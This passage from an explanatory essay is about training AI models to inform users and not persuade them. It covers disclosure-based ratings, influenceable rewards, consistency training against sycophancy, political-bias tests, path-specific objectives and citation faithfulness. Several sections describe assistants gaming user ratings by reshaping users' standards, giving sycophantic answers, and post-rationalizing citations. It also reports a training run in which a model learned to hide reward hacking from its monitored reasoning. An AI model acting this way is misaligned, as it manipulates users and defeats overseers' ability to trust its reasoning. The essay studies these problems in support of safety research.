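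A shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution as soon as it arrives. Dana may have to wait years to learn whether a later start raises grades, and no outcome will settle the value part of her belief. For a belief like hers, developers could use disclosure instead. A month after the conversation, they could show her what the assistant left out and how else it could have answered, then ask her to rate the conversation.

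### When hindsight fails

Suppose a hundred people in Dana's position rate each of two assistants. The informing assistant explains both sides. Users find this useful but a little tiring, and all of them give it 4 out of 5. The persuading assistant makes a stirring case for a later start and leaves out the drawbacks. Eighty users give it a 5 and twenty give it a 3, for an average of 4.6, so training on these ratings favors the persuading assistant.

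A month later, the developers tell all the users what their assistant left out. The informing assistant left out nothing important, so its ratings don't change. But sixty of the people who gave the persuading assistant a 5 now feel misled and lower their rating to 2. Its average falls to 2.8, and training favors the informing assistant.

Now suppose the persuading assistant also changes how people will judge it later. While making its case, it suggests that people who dwell on drawbacks are usually just afraid of change, and that a caring parent puts sleep first. When these users learn about the supermarket shifts, most of them don't mind, and only ten feel misled.

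| | Average at the end of the chat | Average after disclosure | Average after disclosure if the assistant has also changed users' standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing assistant | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Persuading assistant | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Each person who feels misled lowers the persuading assistant's average by 0.03, so it has the higher average whenever fewer than twenty people feel misled. It doesn't have to make everyone indifferent to the omissions. It also doesn't need a plan to influence people, because if some of its phrases happen to make them more forgiving a month later, training will make those phrases more common.

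By the end, the users know everything the developers could tell them, and most still approve. Christman tried to exclude this situation by requiring that nothing distort a person's reflection, but the ratings contain no sign of such a distortion.

Liang and colleagues assume in their theory that the user's preferences stay the same. That is reasonable for someone who needs a certain kind of television, but less so for Dana, who had no opinion about school hours before the conversations began.

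### Whose judgment should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory for such cases. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system that acts in a series of steps. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The system's task is to maximize its total expected reward.

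Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′) because people in different cognitive states can judge the same event differently. An action can also change θ, so the system can affect both what happens and the standard she judges it by. If no single way of acting is best by all the standards she could come to have, someone has to decide which standards count.

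The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, Bob values being shown this content at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values each further showing at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0 and the system adds up his judgments as he makes them, showing him conspiracy content at every one of H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1). The total is 0 over two steps and 100 over three, so with three or more steps the system does best by converting him.

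Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please later |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The system may prevent the person from changing his mind for good reasons |
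| The person as he would have become without the system | The system can't aim to improve on that, and may still influence him in unwanted ways |
| The person at each moment, if the system may not alter how he develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | The system can still gain from influence that works at once, as clickbait does |
| An ideal version of the person | Somebody has to choose the ideal, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
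| Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often, only doing nothing is acceptable |

Ordinary preference training most resembles the second answer, because people judge a reply after reading it. Asking Dana a month later resembles it even more.

If Dana's earlier self made the decision, the assistant would no longer be directly rewarded for changing her mind. But if she had asked in early September for only cheerful stories, the assistant would have to keep sending only those in October, even after she came to want the full picture.

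Relying on the earlier self's judgment can also lead a system to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves only his present ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

The most cautious answer is to require every version of the person to agree. This rules out converting Bob, because his earlier self objects. But it could also rule out the conversations with GPT-4 Turbo that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, if some of those people would have objected beforehand to having their minds changed. It could rule out most teaching about contested subjects for the same reason.

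Carroll and colleagues point out that the same ratings can describe influence that seems objectionable or influence that seems welcome. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, hates the idea of giving up his beliefs, and would be glad afterward if the system changed his mind. His ratings before and after could be the same as when the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, though most people would judge the two cases differently. No rule for combining his ratings can distinguish them. We would also have to know how the system changed his mind, for example whether it gave him evidence he could check or wore him down.

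### A fixed panel or a simulated Dana

Developers could instead ask people whom the assistant can't influence over time, such as a fixed panel that reads conversations without taking part in them. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that independent raters will produce less sycophantic models than raters who wrote the prompts, because independent raters are less likely to share the mistakes in those prompts.

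A panel would make it harder for an assistant to target people like the susceptible 2% of users. But the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that evaluators who never chat with a model can still come to accept more of its wrong answers. The panel's approval is also different from Dana's own, and its members might reward the assistant for persuading her of their views.

Training could instead use a simulated Dana. A model could take everything known about her in September, add a full account of what the assistant did, and predict whether she would endorse the result. The assistant couldn't earn a higher score by changing the real Dana's later opinions, because they would play no part. But the simulation would be a version of the ideal judge in the table, so someone would still have to choose which facts she learns and in what order, and those choices can steer a simulated person just as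 they can a real one.

The simulation may also be too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question made 14 models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by an average of 7 percentage points. They tested assistants, not simulated users, but a simulated Dana would also depend on a profile. In a separate experiment, they identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. Training a small model with a judge that emphasized these values produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training with one that played them down.

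A model can also learn the mistakes of a judge that never changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chatbot. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a live test, one measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model, and they now aim to keep its preference for a new version below 65%. A simulated Dana would need a similar limit and regular comparison with what real people say after disclosure.

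Real people's answers may be more useful as a warning than as a reward. If Dana objects once she learns what the assistant left out, that is good evidence that something went wrong, but her approval would be much weaker evidence that nothing did. Developers could therefore penalize an assistant for each user who feels misled and give it no credit for users who don't. In the invented example, the informing assistant would then score better, with 0 complaints against 10, even after the persuading assistant had changed people's standards. But the persuading assistant would still gain by reducing its complaints from 60 to 10 without informing anyone better. An assistant that refused to discuss school hours would also score as well as the informing one.

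## Training a model for robustness and for honest sourcing

Ratings and complaints depend on what Dana reports about her own belief. Developers can instead set requirements for the assistant's answers, which they can check without asking her. Counterfactual robustness and sensitivity to sources suit this approach best. If the assistant's answer changes with Dana's hints, her belief will depend on those hints, and if the assistant hides or misreports its sources, she can't weigh them.

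### The same question with and without a hint

Suppose Dana asks whether later school starts raise grades, then asks again in a new conversation and adds that she is pretty sure they do. Her opinion is almost no evidence about how start times affect grades, so the assistant's answer should stay the same. Gutoreva and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance, in which the model's behavior changes when only the user's preference has changed.

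In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a hint. They call the plain question the clean prompt and the version with a hint the wrapped prompt. In one wrapped prompt, the user asks what 2 + 2 is, gives the choices (A) 5 and (B) 4, and says he likes A.

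Their first method, which other researchers had introduced, trains the model on its own answers. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developers save that answer, y. They then train the model to give y in response to the wrapped prompt. Training tries to reduce the loss, −log p(y | wrapped prompt). If the hint lowers the probability of y to 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1.

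The second method compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. It penalizes the squared difference between the two prompts' activations over the closing text that both prompts share. Neither method needs a set of correct answers, because the model's response to the clean prompt serves as the target.

Irpan and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which three of the models avoided that answer.

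| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without hints changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic of the three.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) improve on the first method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They argue that a model trained on saved answers tends to memorize their surface form. They instead have the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at each training step, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each piece of the answer. Across three models, this reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training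 on saved answers reduced it to 11.2%.

All these methods assume that the model answers well when nobody gives it a hint. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' arithmetic and then checked whether they would confirm wrong answers. When they applied the two methods of Irpan and colleagues to these models, sycophancy increased by an average of 10.0 percentage points with training on answers and 18.8 with training on activations. They explain that the models' supposedly clean answers were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the sycophancy. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training.

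The usual measure of success, how often a model changes its answer, can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this rate depends on both how far a user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a hint divides the odds of the correct answer by five in each of two models. One falls from 95% to 79% and keeps its answer, while the other falls from 75% to about 38% and switches. The hint had the same force in both, but only the second model counts as sycophantic. A model that resists hints about arithmetic might therefore give way on the effects of school hours, where the evidence is weaker.

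Developers also have to decide which hints are irrelevant. If Dana mentions that her town has no late buses, the assistant should take that into account. If she says that family time matters most to her, that should affect its advice about what to support but not what it reports about grades. Irpan and colleagues warn that their training could teach a model to ignore too much. An assistant that gave everyone identical advice about the trade-off would be consistent, but it would ignore the circumstances and values of the people who have to live with the result.

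### Treating both sides alike

An assistant can ignore Dana's hints and still favor one side of a political question. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests from opposing perspectives, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. A grader model checks whether both replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether each reply acknowledges the other side.

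On 1,350 pairs of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking matters less than the method. Claude and GPT-5 agreed as graders 92% of the time, more often than human graders did in a similar test, but two graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

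Paired requests mainly test whether an assistant helps people on opposite sides equally well. But Dana was undecided in September. An assistant could write equally good essays for and against a later start and still lean toward one side when an undecided person asks what the town should do.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is closer to her situation because it includes neutral questions. It covers 100 topics, with questions on each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions.

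OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Since most conversations have nothing to do with politics, Dana can't tell from this figure how likely bias is when she asks about school policy. The test also excluded web search and the selection of sources. If an assistant finds five studies and shows Dana three, its selection may skew her evidence before it starts writing its answer.

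In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved from testing models to training them. They argue that bias lies in inconsistency, so a critic who is equally harsh on everyone isn't biased. Their benchmark gives a model the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and checks whether its rhetoric is equally fair to both and whether it is helpful. The helpfulness check catches a model that treats both sides alike by hedging about everything, and the fairness check catches one that is helpful but manipulative because it adopts whatever slant the user asks for.

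For the prompts that train balanced rhetoric, Phan and colleagues multiplied a balance score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless reply received no reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about a thousand prompts. Its score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's paired requests, its score rose from 82% to 98%.

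Another model wrote two sample answers to each question, one leaning left and one leaning right, and a reply gets the highest balance score when it falls midway between them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one sample is more extreme than the other, the trained model will learn the resulting tilt. The midpoint is also the wrong target for factual questions on which the evidence favors one side.

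### When everyone gets the same slanted answer

Making an assistant consistent can make its errors harder to notice. Suppose 500 residents ask the same assistant about grades and, depending on how they word the question, it tells 400 of them that grades rise and 100 that they don't. At the next school board meeting, the two groups will discover that they disagree, and someone may look up the studies. After consistency training, the assistant tells all 500 that grades rise. If that answer is wrong, the assistant has given nobody at the meeting a reason to question it.

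Asking a different company's assistant may not help either. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it, and wrote a neutral passage, and the researchers measured where the neutral passage fell between the two arguments. Differences connected with language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this measure, and differences connected with the model for only 12%. In a separate check, a judge model rated 14.5% of the paired arguments as uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, where every model leaned in the same direction.

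This limits what researchers can learn from the slant gap. If they compare Dana's assistant with Ruth's and find no difference in what users come to believe, the two assistants may be free of slant or may share the same one. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the assistants opposed slants, but the comparison then measures how easily users are swayed rather than which slant the ordinary assistant has.

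### Ignoring reward that comes through belief

Consistency training changes what the assistant writes. Another approach changes what it gains by writing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with a causal diagram. In Dana's case, the assistant's reply can affect her rating along two paths:

```
Direct path:          reply → rating
Path through belief:  reply → Dana's belief → rating
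```

Along the direct path, Dana likes the reply because it is clear and answers her question. Along the other, the reply first persuades her that school should start later, and she then rates it highly because she agrees with it. Ordinary training rewards both. Farquhar and colleagues would call her belief a "delicate" part of the situation, meaning that it is hard to specify which belief she ought to have and easy to do harm by trying to influence it. Their examples include people's political beliefs.

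They propose calculating the reward as if the reply had not changed Dana's belief. Let R(a, b) be the rating that someone with belief b would give reply a, and let B(a) be the belief Dana would have after reading a. Ordinary training maximizes R(a, B(a)), while a path-specific objective maximizes R(a, B(a₀)), where a₀ is some default reply.

Suppose a supporter of later starts would rate a stirring reply 4.6 out of 5, someone undecided would rate it 3.4, and either would rate an informative reply 4.0. The stirring reply turns Dana into a supporter, so ordinary training scores it 4.6 and favors it. If the default reply would have left her undecided, the path-specific objective scores the stirring reply 3.4 and favors the informative one.

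This removes the incentive to change Dana's belief but does not prevent the assistant from changing it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person beside a river blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will still be standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

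Farquhar and colleagues also tried the objective in a simulated recommender system whose users grew fonder of whatever topics it showed them. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused a little.

So the objective makes a system safe only if influence the system has no incentive to exert rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this may be true of political beliefs, since most people can think critically and are exposed to influences from many directions. But even the neutral chatbot in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues shifted people's views on some topics, which is some reason for doubt. A person who discusses school hours only with her assistant is also exposed to influences from fewer directions than Farquhar and colleagues assume.

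### Can the path through evidence stay open?

A harder problem is that people ask for advice partly in order to change what they believe. If the assistant shows Dana a good study and she is glad to have learned something, the path through her belief seems a perfectly good source of reward. Ideally, training would block only the part of that path that has nothing to do with evidence:

```
Keep:   reply → evidence → Dana's belief → rating
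Block:  reply → flattery, pressure, slanted wording → Dana's belief → rating
```

Developers could try to do this through their choice of default reply, a₀. If a₀ is a plain list of the main findings on both sides, then B(a₀) is the belief Dana would form from the evidence alone. The assistant gains nothing from any further change its tone produces, or from leaving out the drawbacks, because the list includes them.

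This method can't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of evidence. A clear explanation may change Dana's belief more than the list would because it helps her understand the findings, but the method would give no more credit for that than for slick phrasing. The list's order and the choice of what to include may also influence her. For the part of her belief that concerns values, it may not even be possible to say what "the evidence alone" is. A vivid description of a teenager losing his supermarket shift could be emotional pressure, or it could help her appreciate a harm that she had read about and passed over.

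The calculation also requires the belief Dana would have formed after a reply she never read. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't in general determine such effects over more than one step, and that beliefs are hard to observe. They therefore propose estimating the effects in simulation.

### Simulated users

Developers can rerun a simulated Dana's first conversation about school hours as many times as they like. They could run it in four ways, giving the assistant either mostly favorable or mostly unfavorable studies and a hidden instruction to lean one way or the other. By comparing the simulated beliefs, they could estimate how much her belief depends on the assistant's slant (the slant gap) and how much it depends on the studies (the evidence gap). They could then reward the assistant for a small slant gap and a large evidence gap, which it could achieve by reporting the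 studies faithfully and resisting the instruction to lean.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai, 2023) reproduced the results of several classic experiments with simulated participants, but some models simulated people who answered general-knowledge questions far more accurately than real people do. A simulated Dana might likewise already know the research on sleep and resist a slanted summary that would persuade the real Dana. The developers would then underestimate the slant gap. The simulated Dana might also share the assistant's slant and so not notice it.

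Developers should therefore check the simulation against experiments on people, such as the one on defense spending by Wise and colleagues. If the chatbot's slant did not sway simulated participants in that experiment, the simulation would be unsafe to use for training. Even a simulation that passes would need regular checks, because training would favor any forms of persuasion that the simulation missed. For example, if real users respond to flattery but simulated users never do, training would not penalize an assistant for flattering users.

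### Citations and confidence

To train a model to source its claims honestly, a developer can have a second model check each claim in an answer against the page cited for it. An answer with support for three of its four claims might receive a reward of 0.75. In 2022, DeepMind researchers took a similar approach with a system called GopherCite, rewarding answers that raters found both plausible and supported by a quotation. They warned that a claim with supporting evidence can still be false.

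An assistant could raise its score by making only claims that are easy to cite, such as that teenagers need sleep, so developers would have to check that it also answers the question. They would also need to discourage it from citing many articles that all rely on one source. One way is to give the assistant a folder of articles, several of which repeat a single study, and reward it for telling the user about the repetition.

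A citation can support a claim even if the assistant didn't use the source to produce its answer. Suppose the assistant writes that grades rise because its training data often contained that claim, then searches for a page that agrees. The checker will find that the page supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. If Dana reads the cited study and finds a flaw, she may expect the assistant to become less confident, even though its answer never depended on the study.

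Developers can test for this by editing the study on the page to report no improvement. If the assistant still writes that grades rise, the study probably didn't determine its answer. But an assistant that has learned about twenty other studies is right not to reverse itself because of one. So it would be better to reward the assistant for describing the source's role accurately, for instance by explaining that it is relying on general background and that the linked study is an example.

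Calibration means that an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Developers can encourage it with a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the assistant's stated confidence in a claim and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average penalty is lowest when the assistant states the true rate. If claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 95% gives about 0.27.

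The penalty is also lower when an assistant distinguishes strong claims from weak ones. Suppose half of its claims are 95% likely to be true, like the one about sleep, and half are 65% likely, like the one about grades. If it states 80% confidence in every claim, it is calibrated overall, but Dana can't tell which claim to check. Its average penalty is then 0.16, compared with about 0.14 if it states 95% for the first group and 65% for the second.

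This works only where someone can eventually establish the truth. Developers could score the assistant's claims against studies that came out after its training ended, but they have no outcome that would show whether sleep matters more than free afternoons. A high percentage attached to that judgment would be misleading even if the assistant had learned to calibrate its other claims well.

Developers who penalize signs of a slant or a made-up source in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer also risk teaching the model to hide them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, became 61% less frequent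 in the reasoning, but signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. An assistant could likewise learn to stop writing "this order will persuade her" while still using that order.

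### The five signals compared

The signals for robustness and sourcing are quick and inexpensive to collect because they come from the assistant's own output. They are also indirect for that reason, since an assistant could pass every test even if the user never opens a link. Signals for the other criteria depend more on what happens to people. To test acquisition, for example, developers could remove flattery or pressure from randomly chosen replies and see whether users' beliefs change less.

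| Criterion | Observable signal | Delay | Cost | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Whether users still approve after learning what the assistant left out | About a month | Moderate, because developers must prepare disclosures and contact users again | Change the standards by which users will later judge the conversation |
| Acquisition | How much less users' beliefs change without flattery or pressure | Minutes to days | High, because it takes experiments on many people | Persuade with more one-sided claims than anyone can check |
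| Counterfactual robustness | Whether answers stay the same when only the user's hint changes, and treat opposing sides alike | Almost none | Low, because models can generate and grade the prompts | Give everyone the same slanted or evasive answer |
| Sensitivity to sources | Whether citations support claims and stated confidence matches accuracy | Seconds for citations, possibly years for unsettled facts | Low for citations, higher where experts must establish the truth | Cite suitable pages that played no part in the answer |
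| Understanding | Whether users can later explain and apply the reasons unaided | About a month | High, because one comparison can take thousands of people | Coach users on the likely test questions |
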